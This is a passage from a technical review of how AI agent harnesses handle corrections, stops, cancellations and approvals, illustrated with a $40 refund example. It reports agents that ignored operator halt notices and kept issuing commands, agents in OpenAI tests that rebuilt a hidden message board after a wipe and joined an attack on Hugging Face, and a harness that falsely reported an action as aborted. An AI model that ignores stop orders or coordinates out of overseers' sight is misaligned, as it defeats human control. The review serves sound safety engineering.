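| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

(Captions in the paper's appendix reverse the labels for revisions and retractions, but the success curves in the main text support this reading.)

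The agents clearly used the messages. But these figures don't show how much harm the interruption did, because the agents in the comparison runs never had the right request. An agent that had the full request from the start might also have failed many of these tasks.

The figures for actions and generated text have the same weakness. Additions changed the average number of actions by less than one, but they increased the text the models generated, by 38 tokens for Qwen3 and 1,699 for Haiku. The largest increases generally came in tasks that the agent failed with or without the message. Opus averaged 12.0 actions instead of 16.3 after a revision, and 12.1 instead of 20.2 after a retraction. These reductions are relative to an agent that carried on with a mistaken or overly strict request.

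Zou and colleagues also split the missing information across up to three messages. Opus succeeded in 5% of tasks with no messages, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with all three. DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate fell slightly, from 21.2% with two messages to 20.6% with three. The request was incomplete until the last message arrived, so the general rise doesn't show that more interruptions are better.

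The results on timing are less reliable. Opus succeeded 57% of the time when the message came 80% of the way through the task, and 47% when it came at 20%. Zou and colleagues conclude that smaller models do worse with late messages, citing Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.1. But in the table of results, those two models have identical scores on every website at three of the four positions, which suggests a copying error. Haiku's score at the 60% position is also inconsistent, at 28% in that table but 38% elsewhere in the paper.

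In one published example, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user asked it to start from Randyland, an attraction in Pittsburgh, instead. In the failed run, the agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the route form, then reported times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it changed the form and recalculated the times.

At worst, the agent in this example has to fill in a form again because of the old request. Zou and colleagues state that their interruptions do not invalidate progress already made, so InterruptBench leaves out the hardest case, in which the agent has already done something that the new instruction rules out, such as paying a refund.

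### Corrections that contradict finished work

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, tested this case. They sort actions into four classes:

- actions that change nothing, such as a stock check (they call these "idempotent", which is narrower than the usual meaning);
- reversible actions, which have an exact inverse, such as creating a file;
- compensable actions, which a second action can make acceptable, such as sending an email and then a correction;
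- irreversible actions, such as a settled payment.

If a new instruction conflicts with a compensable action the agent has already taken, the agent must compensate for it. If the action is irreversible, no agent can fully satisfy the new instruction. Zhai and colleagues present this as a proof, but it follows almost immediately from how they define the classes of action. The practical point is still sound, because a better model can't recover a settled payment. Developers have to either provide tools that can undo their own effects or schedule irreversible steps later.

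Their method looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction. It returns the agent to the point just before that action, undoes or compensates for everything the agent did afterwards, and makes a new plan. They tested it in simulated tasks such as planning an event, where each new instruction contradicted something the agent had already done. A language model graded the results from 1 to 5:

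| Response to the new instruction | Quality | Finished actions discarded | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed: agent had it from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77,100 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116,600 |
| Return to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Add it to the conversation and continue | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

The method in the fourth row is closest to ordinary steering. With DeepSeek-V3, it did better than ignoring the instruction but left the old action in place. Returning to the conflict worked about as well as restarting and discarded far fewer finished actions, although it used more tokens. With GPT-4o-mini, however, returning to the conflict scored only 0.03 higher than continuing.

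The test also overstates how well the method works. The method discarded less than one action per run on average, which suggests that the new instruction usually came right after the action it contradicted. If the instruction came later, the method would also undo any actions in between that were still correct. For example, if the agent refunded one order, correctly emailed a supplier about another, and was then told not to give the refund, it would send the supplier an unnecessary correction.

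The scheme also treats every action as either done or not done. At 6 seconds the refund is still in progress, so the agent doesn't know whether there is anything to compensate for.

Current models also struggle when circumstances change partway through a task. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) saved the state of 17 coding systems mid-task and continued each run twice, once unchanged and once with changed circumstances. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67.35% of the unchanged continuations and 24.79% of the changed ones. Claude Fable 5.1's success rate fell from 62.01% to 18.33%.

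These drops overstate the difficulty of steering, for two reasons. Only three of the twelve kinds of change concern what the user wants or tells the agent, while others involve a colleague's edits or a broken session. The changed runs also had to pass extra checks. In one case, the agent's code passed the original tests, but the run failed partly because the agent had not rechecked the current task information after its last edit.

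The results for individual kinds of change are still poor. When the change revealed a new constraint, 13 of the 17 systems never succeeded in both versions of a run, and the best, Fable 5.1, did so 16.2% of the time. In one test that resembles the refund, a cancellation arrived after an external action had taken effect. GPT-5.6 Sol successfully compensated for the action but failed a check on whether it had preserved other work.

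Late changes were harder for the strongest systems. Astra's success rate in both versions was about 20 percentage points lower for late changes than for early ones. This is the opposite of what InterruptBench found for Opus. One plausible reason is that a change in SWE-Shift can invalidate earlier work, and an agent has done more work by the time a late change arrives.

### Why models keep to the old goal

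A model can read a correction, act on it and still answer the old question. Thakur, Liao and colleagues (2026) call this "answer-target anchoring" in *SteerSearch*. In their example, a search agent identifies the Harlem Globetrotters as the team a player belonged to, and the user then asks how many countries the team has played in. An anchored model may find the number of countries and still answer with the name of the team.

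Training can reduce this. Thakur and colleagues trained small models on searches interrupted by a new question, and removed any answer the model gave before the last question arrived. Compared with similar training without interruptions, this raised average accuracy on interrupted searches from 11.1% to 31.3% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 36.6% to 44.6% for a 4-billion-parameter one. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same. These agents only searched for information, so the experiment doesn't show whether such training would teach a model to deal with an action it had already taken, such as sending a refund.

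Huang and colleagues found another sign that the old conversation hurts models' performance. In five systems, they added a notice of the change, then a fresh reading of the current state, and then removed the dialogue from before the change. Removing the dialogue gave the largest improvement in four of the five. But a harness that removes old dialogue has to keep the record of pending and completed writes, or the agent will lack that information, as a restarted run does.

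The wording of a correction also matters. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) tested agents that train other models and tend to commit to one strategy early. A single mid-run instruction to switch to a named alternative raised the final score on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.44 points. When the researchers only asked the agent to reconsider, it kept its strategy every time. This suggests that an agent issuing a refund is more likely to change its plan if the user says "Give store credit instead" than if the user asks "Are you sure about the refund?"

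### RETIRE: withdrawing the old plan's output

When a harness abandons a plan that the model is still generating, the server running the model may have output from the old plan waiting to be sent, and may still be computing more. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Serving a Revisable World*, measured this at NVIDIA using vLLM, a program for running language models. In 18 ordinary aborts, 170 tokens from the old plan still reached the application after a new plan had replaced it.

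Their system, RETIRE, gives each plan a version number and attaches that number to all of the plan's work. When the harness replaces a plan, RETIRE proceeds in five stages:

1. It makes the new version current, so the old plan immediately loses permission to publish output.
2. It stops the old plan's computation at the next safe point.
3. It works out which completed computation the new plan can reuse, such as the processing of a shared prompt.
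4. It starts the new plan.
5. It frees the old plan's remaining memory in the background.

The server checks the version again when it delivers each piece of output, so text that the old plan produced before the change but that is still queued never reaches the application. The old computation may continue for a moment, but the server does not deliver its results.

| Measure | Ordinary abort | RETIRE |
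|---|---|---|
| Leftover tokens delivered in 18 aborts | 170 | 0 |
| Time to stop old work on a long prompt | 3,213 ms | 129 ms |
| Time until the new plan's first token | 1,127 ms | 951 ms |
| Leftover tokens in a two-minute burst of changes | 40,499 | 0 |
| Final plans that produced output in that burst | 3 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

The third row shows a median improvement of 17.1% in paired runs against an ordinary server that reused none of its earlier computation. When the server's normal cache still held everything the new plan needed, RETIRE was 1% to 2% slower. Zhang and colleagues took the burst from real interruptions of coding agents, but they chose the busiest two minutes of a month, so most users would see a much smaller benefit.

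RETIRE can block output because all of it passes through a server that checks the version number. In the refund example, it could have stopped a refund call that was still waiting on that server. But by 6 seconds the request has reached the payment service, which doesn't check the plan's version and would pay the refund even if the plan had been withdrawn. Zhang and colleagues leave external actions to the harness, which can refuse to start new ones but can't make the payment service discard a request it already has.

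## Stopping: what a pause, a cancellation or a deadline guarantees

If the user presses stop at 11 seconds, just as the refund call times out, they probably expect that no new actions will start and that any still under way will not take effect. The harness can ensure that no new actions start by refusing to start them. Whether an action already under way takes effect depends on how far it has got, which is unknown for the refund.

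A pause holds a run until someone decides whether it may continue. A cancellation is a request to end work that has already started. A deadline ends the wait after a set time and usually triggers a cancellation too.

### From queued to acknowledged

A write passes through four stages, and a stop can do less at each one:

| Stage | State of the write | What a stop can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Queued | The model has requested it, but the harness has not started it | Prevent it for certain |
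| Running | The tool has started, but the write has not taken effect | Prevent it, if the stop reaches the tool in time and the tool can end |
| Committed | It has taken effect, but the harness has no confirmation | Prevent only later actions |
| Acknowledged | The harness has the confirmation | Prevent only later actions, though the agent now knows what it may need to compensate for |

Some writes have more than one commit point. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) gives the example of a card payment, which a shop may first authorize and then capture. A stop between the two steps prevents the capture but leaves the authorization in place, and someone has to release it separately.

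At 11 seconds the refund could still be running or already committed, so the harness should record its outcome as unknown, not as cancelled. The agent hasn't requested the email yet, so the stop prevents it from being sent.

Much of what a stop can prevent may be work that the agent hasn't requested yet. In *AIRLOCK*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) ran workflows in which one agent's faulty output spread to others, and raised an alert partway through. Of the 76 harmful actions that a response could still have prevented, the agents had issued only one when the alert came. Clearing the queue would therefore have prevented almost none of them unless the stop also kept the agents from making new calls.

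A stop also takes time to arrive. The system that Zhan and colleagues built counts a stop command as useful against an action only if:

$$t_{\text{now}} + \beta + L < d$$

Here $t_{\text{now}}$ is the current time, $\beta$ is an allowance of 50 milliseconds for planning, $L$ is the expected limit on how long the command takes to arrive, and $d$ is the earliest time at which the action could take effect. The researchers set $L$ to 400 milliseconds after pilot runs. In the main runs, the 99th-percentile delay at the busiest site reached 2,299 milliseconds, so some commands that seemed to be in time would have arrived too late. For the refund, $d$ can't be known because the payment service could pay at any moment.

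### Cancellation is usually a request

In cooperative cancellation, the harness signals the tool to stop, and the tool has to check for the signal and end itself. This lets the tool stop at a safe point, such as between two files. Forced termination ends the tool's process whether or not the tool responds to a signal.

Cancellation in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is cooperative. *Cancellation*, part of the documentation for MCP's Ruby development kit, explains that the kit does not forcibly end a tool's code. It gives the tool a token, which a long-running tool has to check from time to time. The C# kit passes tools a similar token. A tool that sends a refund in a single blocking request cannot check the token between sending the request and receiving the reply.

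The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a server stop processing a cancelled request, free its resources and send no response. The server may ignore the cancellation if it has already finished the request or can't cancel it. The client should ignore any response that arrives after it cancels. The cancellation message also gets no reply.

These rules work well for a slow search whose result nobody needs any more, but badly for a refund, because silence after a cancellation doesn't show whether the server stopped in time. If the confirmation arrived at 14 seconds, a client that followed the recommendation would discard the only message that could show whether the server had stopped. When the client cancels by closing the connection, the confirmation can't arrive at all. On other connections, a harness could keep a late confirmation in its registry of pending work, since ignoring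 it is only a recommendation.

A deadline has the same limits. The specification recommends that the client cancel a request that exceeds its time limit and stop waiting for it. It also recommends a maximum time that applies even if the server keeps reporting progress. When the refund timed out at 11 seconds, the client would therefore normally send a cancellation, whether or not the user pressed anything.

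The Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to agents, lets the side that cancels wait for a response and has an error code for cancelled requests. This is better for writes because the caller can receive a report, but the report is only as reliable as the tool's information about what happened. If a tool sends a refund request and then stops waiting for the result, a report of "cancelled" could be wrong because the refund may still go through.

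Sometimes a cancellation request never reaches the tool. In the bug report *Cursor doesn't send MCP cancellation notifications when user clicks cancel button*, a user of the Cursor code editor reports that a tool kept running on the server after they clicked cancel. The MCP specification recommends that an application show when someone has requested cancellation. "Cancellation requested" is a more accurate label than "cancelled" until the harness knows the outcome.

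### Commands that outlive the stop

Joshi's Crewroom harness, which reported a timeout while a command kept running, failed similarly on manual stops. When Joshi pressed Ctrl-C four seconds into a 30-second command, the harness immediately recorded the command as "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished making its change. This happened in all three runs.

When Joshi instead killed the harness, the command died with it, again in all three runs. After the session resumed, the model read that the outcome was unknown and that it should check. The ordinary stop had produced a confident but false report, although the harness correctly made no new request to the model afterwards. These were only a few runs, but they show why a stop needs its own tests.

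A false report that a refund was aborted gives the model good reason to send the refund again when the user asks it to continue. Joshi suggests different messages for calls that never ran and calls that started but did not finish. When someone presses stop, the harness should also withdraw any open approval requests, because a late click on "Allow" could otherwise run the step.

Forced termination would have ended Joshi's command if the harness had killed the whole process group, meaning the command and the programs it had started. But killing a local process can't recall a request it has already sent, and it can leave a batch of refunds half done. In 15 of Joshi's 88 one-shot runs, programs that tools had started were also still running one second after the harness exited.

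Stopping was common for one Crewroom user. In about three weeks of that user's logs, Joshi counted 40 turns that the user had stopped and 320 that had completed.

### Testing the frameworks

Most developers don't write a harness from nothing. They use a framework, a library that supplies the agent's loop along with ready-made ways to pause, cancel and set deadlines. Khan tested whether these features stop the agent's actions, using four rules:

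- **Pause:** while a run is waiting for a person's decision, none of the effects that the pause should hold back happens.
- **Rejection:** an action that the person rejects never happens.
- **Resumption:** when the run continues, each action happens at most once.
- **Cancellation and deadlines:** once the caller has learned of the stop, no further effect of the run happens.

The tests used small, fixed workflows with no language model, so the results depended only on the framework. Each action added an entry to a log at its commit point instead of making a real payment or sending a real email. Khan decided in advance what would count as a violation, then checked whether the entry appeared before or after the stop. These tests are a good way to establish that a failure can occur, but they don't measure how often it occurs in practice.

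Khan tested six frameworks in the versions current in July 2026. Five have an approval gate, which holds an action until a person approves or rejects it. In the sixth, CrewAI, review comes only after the tool has run.

| Framework | Parallel action ran during the pause | Earlier action repeated on resumption | Effect after cancellation | Effect after the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
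| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI | No approval gate | Not tested | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes, but before the caller saw the timeout |

#### Actions that run during a pause

In all five frameworks with an approval gate, an action running in parallel with the gate took effect while the run was waiting for a decision. Suppose the agent requests the refund and an email announcing it in the same reply, and only the refund needs a supervisor's approval. The email goes out while the refund waits, so if the supervisor rejects the refund, the customer has already been told to expect it.

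The supervisor couldn't prevent this by answering faster. LangGraph, for example, runs a workflow in steps and, in each step, starts every ready action at the same time. An approval gate suspends only its own branch, and the other actions in that step finish before the framework returns control to the program that can deliver the person's answer. In one demonstration, a real web request arrived 512 milliseconds before Khan's script delivered the rejection.

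Khan then generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph to check that the result didn't depend on a few hand-written examples. Each had between three and eight nodes, the units of work in a LangGraph workflow. One was an approval gate in a random position, and between one and three were writes. The outcome depended entirely on where the write stood in relation to the gate:

| Position of the write | Ran during the pause |
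|---|---|
| Parallel to the gate, in the same step | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel to the gate, in a later step | 0 of 331 |
| Behind the gate | 0 of 363 |

The gate reliably held back the actions behind it, and the pause stopped later steps from starting. The failure was limited to actions that started in the same step as the gate. A developer could avoid it in LangGraph by keeping writes out of any step that contains an approval, though less would then run in parallel. Khan also built SoundGate, an external gate that holds back each write separately.

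#### Actions that happen twice

When a LangGraph run resumes, it reruns the paused node from the beginning. If that node sent a refund before asking whether to send an email, approving the email would send the refund again. LangGraph's documentation describes this behaviour, and Khan found it in both the Python and JavaScript versions.

In the 1,000 random workflows, the node containing the approval ran again every time, but each completed write in another node happened only once. Putting the refund in its own node would therefore have avoided this repeat. An idempotency key would also protect against it if the payment service accepted one and the harness reused the same key on the second run. LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK avoided the problem by keeping a record of completed work.

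#### Effects after a cancellation or deadline

Whether a cancellation worked depended on how the developer had written the tool. Python can interrupt an asynchronous function at the points where it waits for something else. It can't interrupt blocking code on a worker thread, a separate line of execution that frameworks use to keep a slow tool from holding up everything else. In all five Python frameworks, blocking tools on worker threads completed their actions after the caller had learned of the cancellation. Asynchronous tools stopped cleanly in the three Python frameworks where Khan tested them. In LangGraph.js, even asynchronous code kept running, because JavaScript has no way to interrupt it.

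Two versions of the same refund tool could look identical to the model and the user, even though only one responds to the stop button.

The frameworks varied more in how they handled deadlines. The OpenAI Agents SDK refused to put a time limit on a tool it couldn't interrupt, which is inconvenient but avoids promising a deadline it can't enforce. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late work had finished, so the caller waited past the deadline and the action still happened. LangGraph's Python version and Microsoft Agent Framework had no time limit of their own for a whole run, so Khan imposed one from the surrounding program. This is a common workaround, and it is partly responsible for their failures.

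#### Would a more durable engine help?

Temporal, an engine built to let long-running programs survive crashes, is an obvious alternative. It records the result of each completed action and, on a later run, returns that record instead of repeating the action. Khan ran the same tests on it. It passed the resumption test, since the earlier action had still happened only once after a forced restart that replayed the whole history.

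Temporal behaved like the agent frameworks in the other tests. A parallel action took effect while the workflow waited for a decision, and an action that exceeded its deadline still completed. A blocking action also completed after a cancellation, unless it regularly contacted the engine, which let it receive the cancellation and stop. These results don't contradict Temporal's documentation, which describes cancellation as cooperative and doesn't suggest that waiting in one branch pauses the others. Moving an agent to such an engine therefore solves the problem of repeated actions, but a pause still doesn't stop parallel actions.

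### Did the frameworks promise a full stop?

A maintainer could reply that these features were never meant to pause the whole run. An approval gate protects the action behind it, and parallel branches exist so that one can continue while another waits. Developers who want a second action to wait too should put a gate in front of it.

Khan accepts that no framework formally promises a full barrier, and calls the problem a mismatch between what operators expect and what they get. The evidence for that expectation is mostly the wording of documentation. LangGraph's documentation says its feature lets developers "pause graph execution", which suggests that the whole workflow pauses, not just one branch. Khan found no framework documentation stating that parallel actions continue during an approval pause. One of LangGraph's own maintainers had also opened an issue about how it handles several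 pauses at once.

Khan's argument is weaker where it uses a refund to illustrate what operators expect. In the example, someone requires approval before a refund and therefore assumes that the refund will wait. In the random workflows, actions behind the approval gate always did wait. The actions that ran without waiting were parallel to the gate, so the tests don't show a framework issuing a refund while a supervisor was still considering it.

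The maintainer's reply is therefore adequate for a developer who has put a gate in front of every important write, but less so for a person who presses "pause", or sees "paused" on a screen, and assumes that nothing is happening. It also doesn't justify reporting a cancellation or timeout while the tool can still act. Whatever the frameworks' designers intended, developers shouldn't rely on a pause for one action to hold back another.

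### How often this is likely to happen

A parallel action can run despite a pause only if the model or the workflow starts it at the same time as the gate. Khan first used ten tasks written for the purpose to measure how often models put an important action and a harmless lookup in the same reply. GPT-4o did so in 14% of the runs in which it called the important tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%.

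Khan then took three tasks that had provoked this pattern and connected four models to a real LangGraph workflow. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs:

| Model | Runs with an action during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 of 300 |

Whenever a model produced the pattern, the action ran during the pause. This was almost inevitable, because Khan's workflow placed the important action parallel to the approval gate. If the gate had come before that action, only the harmless lookups would have run during the pause. The 215 runs therefore measure how often these models triggered the failure in a workflow that allowed it, not how often a normal approval would fail.

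The results on ordinary tasks were much more reassuring. On τ-bench, an independent benchmark of customer service tasks for shops and airlines, Khan observed that GPT-4o and Claude usually looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. Among 71 replies containing an action that would need approval, none also contained a harmless lookup. GPT-4o requested several changes together in 9 of its 52 such replies, but Claude never did.

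A reply that requests several writes is more worrying, because pausing one write won't necessarily hold back the others. These replies are more likely when a task clearly calls for two independent actions. Khan gave GPT-4o five such tasks, such as deploying software and notifying a team, and it requested both actions together in all 500 runs. Such tasks aren't unusual on τ-bench, where the reference solutions need at least two writes in 45 of 115 shop tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks.

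GPT-4o is an old model, and none of these tests used a model trained for asynchronous calls. A model that starts more work in parallel could trigger the failure more often, but Khan's results don't establish that.

Public bug reports offer a little evidence from real use. Khan found 13 that directly described these kinds of failure, including actions repeated when a task resumed and work that continued after it was cancelled. None described an action taking effect while someone was deciding whether to approve another. This failure may be rare, or users may not notice it.

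### Asking the model to stop

All these tests concern what the software does after a stop. Another approach is to tell the model to stop and rely on it to make no more tool calls. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested this with agents checking the health of a remote server. After its first or second command, the agent received a notice that the operator had halted the operation and that the agent should issue no further commands.

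GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never stopped, in 40 attempts. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was roughly the rest of the task. Neither the timing nor the place where the notice appeared changed this, but the place did affect whether the models acknowledged it:

| Where the notice appeared | Stopped | Mentioned the halt |
|---|---|---|
| In the output of a command | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
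| As a message in the conversation | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Ignoring the stop notice in a command's output is partly defensible, because agents are supposed to be wary of instructions in tool results, which could come from anyone who controls a web page or a file. The conversation is a more natural place for an operator's instructions, but when the notice appeared there, the models typically still finished the task and then mentioned that someone had asked them to stop.

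In a repeat of the test with the notice in the command output, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs, while GPT-4o-mini again never stopped. In a third test, with simulated tools and six models, Gemini stopped in all 20 runs. The other five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in 8 of 100 runs combined.

A request not to start was more effective. When the server showed connecting agents a notice prohibiting automated access, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash withdrew in 66 of 80 runs. This may be because an agent that hasn't begun a task has less to abandon.

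Compliance varies too much between models for an operator to assume it. The results don't show how a current model would respond to a user who typed "stop", because the samples are small, most of the models are old, and the test with a message in the conversation used only two OpenAI models. The task was also harmless, so a model had little reason to think that finishing it would do damage.

Munirathinam also tested a harness that scanned every tool result for the halt notice and ended the loop when it found one. The harness stopped the agent in all 120 runs, compared with 28 of 120 when the same six models had to stop themselves. This is expected by design, since the model gets no further turn. In 60 runs without a notice, the harness never stopped the agent by mistake. But if a harness accepts halt notices from tool results, anyone who can write into those results can stop the agent. A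 stop button connected directly to the harness avoids that problem.

### Stopping several agents

Ending one agent's loop may not be enough when other agents have already used its work. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol through which agents hand tasks to one another. Zhan and colleagues point out that cancellation in A2A applies to individual tasks, so it doesn't reach another agent that has already read the cancelled task's output.

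In a smart-home demonstration of the problem, a planning agent gave an assistant a faulty schedule. If nobody intervened after a late alert, the assistant sent an average of 13 faulty commands to a lamp per run. Blocking the schedule at its source after the alert prevented none of them, because the assistant had already read it. Stopping the whole team of agents prevented all 13, but also stopped the assistant from replying to users.

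Stopping running agents also does nothing about agents that start later. Zhan and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests used a shared package repository as a message board. The experiments were halted and the repository was wiped, but within two days newly started agents had built another board, and about 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

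A central control can at least stop many agents without relying on each one's harness. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes a system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That could cut short an hours-long run, but it would be too slow for the refund example, which finishes within 21 seconds. Stopping a model's output also doesn't by itself withdraw the tool calls it has already made.

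## Approval: what a person's yes or no covers

The $40 refund had no approval gate, so it may already have gone through when a supervisor rejects it at 11 seconds. With a gate, the harness would have held the refund and shown the supervisor a request, and a "no" would have prevented it.

A "yes" is narrower than it looks. The supervisor agrees to a particular call, in circumstances they know about, and presumably expects it to happen soon. An approval therefore binds four things:

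- the tool, so that approving a refund doesn't approve store credit;
- the exact arguments, such as $40, this order and this customer;
- the state of the world that the reviewer saw, such as $60 of the order still being refundable;
- a period of validity, after which the harness has to ask again.

Let $c$ be the approved call, $s_0$ the state the reviewer saw, $F(s)$ the facts in a state $s$ that matter to the decision, and $t_{\text{exp}}$ the time at which the approval expires. The harness may run a call $c'$ at time $t$ only if:

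$$c' = c \;\land\; F(s_t) = F(s_0) \;\land\; t \le t_{\text{exp}} \;\land\; \text{the approval is unused}$$

Without the last condition, one "yes" could pay the customer twice.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, point to a similar rule in European payment law. The code a payer enters for a remote payment is tied to the amount and payee on the screen, and a change to either invalidates the code. In the version they built for agents, a separate program stores the call, shows it to the reviewer and later runs that same stored call. If the agent submits different arguments, nothing runs.

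The reviewer also needs to see the call itself. If the agent writes the request, the reviewer approves the agent's description of the call, which may leave something out. Kodathala and colleagues had 15 language models review tool calls. The models caught 30% of the harmful calls when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read a card generated from the call. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless calls that resembled harmful ones, mostly because of placeholder text in the test materials. No people took part, so this is not evidence about human supervisors.

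Many frameworks bind an approval to fewer than the four things above. Kodathala and colleagues could measure this binding in eight frameworks. Three ran only what the reviewer had approved, one did so with an exception, and four let the arguments change after approval. In five of the eight, a run that was rolled back to an earlier saved state and resumed could use the same approval twice, because the approval had no identifier or expiry of its own.

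Even when the agent makes exactly the call that was approved, the call can do more than the reviewer agreed to. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that marks an invoice as paid, where the database automatically adds a notification that nobody approved. Their system, EffectMatch, compares the approved changes with the actual ones before saving anything. In tests on 12 business tasks, it saved all 36 correct runs and rejected all 117 runs in which the researchers had introduced an error that changed the result. EffectMatch can block unapproved changes only where the harness can inspect them before they become permanent. With an ordinary payment service, it could only compare afterwards.

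### Approval, review, permission and questions

People use "approval" for several arrangements that give a person different amounts of control:

| Kind | Example | What a "yes" settles | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | "Refund $40 on this order?" | This call may run | The call doesn't run |
| Review after an action | A supervisor checks the day's refunds | The result may stand | The result stands anyway |
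| Standing permission | "Always allow refunds up to $50" | Later calls that fit the rule may run | The harness doesn't ask |
| Question for information | "Card refund or store credit?" | The agent knows what the user wants | The agent leaves dependent steps undone |

Some approval steps come after one action and before another. For example, when a person reviews a coding agent's changes, the agent has already written the code, but the project hasn't yet adopted it.

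Products also differ in what one approval prompt covers. Most of the 15 systems surveyed in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ask about each command or call. In others, approval applies to a tool regardless of the command.

Standing permission is the most likely to lead to surprises, because the person agrees to calls they haven't seen. Joshi lists permissions ranging from one exact command to a whole tool, and argues that the harness should show what a permission covers and save it where the model can't edit it. Users often choose broad permissions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands by June 2026. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python program, which is almost the same as allowing everything. Even with a $50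 limit on each refund, an agent could make ten refunds of $40 unless the harness kept track of the total.

A "no" can also be too narrow. Strictly, it refuses one call, but a supervisor who rejects a $40 refund probably doesn't want two $20 refunds either. Joshi warns that a bare "denied" can lead to retries and workarounds, and recommends telling the model who refused and that the action was not performed. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that also passes on the reviewer's reasons. These can matter more than the refusal because they help show what else is ruled out. Store credit is ruled out too if the reason is that the customer has already been compensated, but not if it is that refunds over $30 need a receipt.

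### The gap between check and use

A reviewer decides whether to approve an action based on the facts at that moment, but the action happens later. Programmers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. It exists whenever a program checks something, such as the contents of a file, and then acts as if it hadn't changed. In an agent, the gap is at least as long as the model takes to choose its next step. If a person has to answer in between, it may last hours.

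Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, were the first to study this problem specifically in agents built on language models. They took 66 office tasks, such as handling bank payments and calendars, that each needed at least two tool calls. By hand, they marked 56 of these as having a possible gap, meaning that one call read something and a later call relied on it still being true. This counts opportunities for error, not errors. They then tried three defences with GPT-4o:

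- Rewriting the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later reduced the number of plans with a gap from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools detected 25% of the gaps in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans.
- Fusing two tools into one cut the average time between check and action from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

Together, the defences lowered the share of executed runs with a gap from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three runs across 66 tasks. The 12% is also hard to reconcile with the plans, since by hand labelling, 55 of the 66 had a gap. If the 12% came from the monitor, it may have missed most of the gaps.

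Fusing the check and the action into one tool is the most useful of these ideas, but the model can then no longer choose a different action after seeing the result of the check, so the fused tool needs its own rule for when to stop. When an action needs approval, the fused tool also has to run after the supervisor answers, because a check made before the request is sent could be hours old by the time they say yes.

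There has been little follow-up. A July 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, found only two papers on the problem. The other, *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested ten open-source agents that use web browsers. All ten acted on outdated pages in at least one type of test. In one test, the agent was supposed to buy a ticket if it cost $600 or less, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the model was thinking. Agents that identify buttons by name instead of screen position coped better when the layout moved, but this didn't help when the button stayed in place and the price changed.

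Jiang and colleagues' defence records changes to the page while the model plans. It checks that record just before the agent acts and, if the page has changed, cancels the action and alerts the user. This shortens the period in which a change can go unnoticed from seconds to about a tenth of a second, but doesn't eliminate it.

Expiry is another defence. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, studied automated approvals in five simulated systems that adjust themselves, such as a network of sensors. Of the approvals that were correct when issued, between 3.4% and 24.7% were no longer valid eight simulation steps later. Their method gives each approval its own lifetime:

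$$\delta = \min\left(\delta_{\max}, \frac{\max(m, 0)}{\max(v, \varepsilon)}\right)$$

Here $m$ is how far the relevant figure is from the limit, and $v$ is how much it has recently changed per step. The small number $\varepsilon$ avoids division by zero, and $\delta_{\max}$ is the longest lifetime allowed. If $100 of an order is refundable and the refund is $40, the margin is $60. If that balance has been changing by about $10 a minute, the approval lasts six minutes. If only $45 were refundable, the margin would be $5 and the approval would last 30 seconds.

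This reduced the share of invalid approvals to between 0% and 1.8%. The share could have fallen just because the method blocked more actions, so its effect on performance matters too. Shraga and colleagues measured that effect in one of the five systems, where the method earned the same average reward as using no expiry (−960), while a fixed deadline earned −1200. However, the lifetimes are estimated from recent change, so a sudden large change can invalidate an approval well before it expires.

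### Three hard cases

#### The balance changes after approval

The supervisor approves the $40 refund when $60 of the order is refundable. Before the agent sends it, a colleague refunds the customer $30, which leaves $30 refundable.

A short expiry makes this less likely but can't prevent it, because the colleague might act one second after the approval. The harness should check the balance just before sending the refund and, if it has changed, ask the supervisor again. It shouldn't reduce the refund to $30, since nobody approved that amount.

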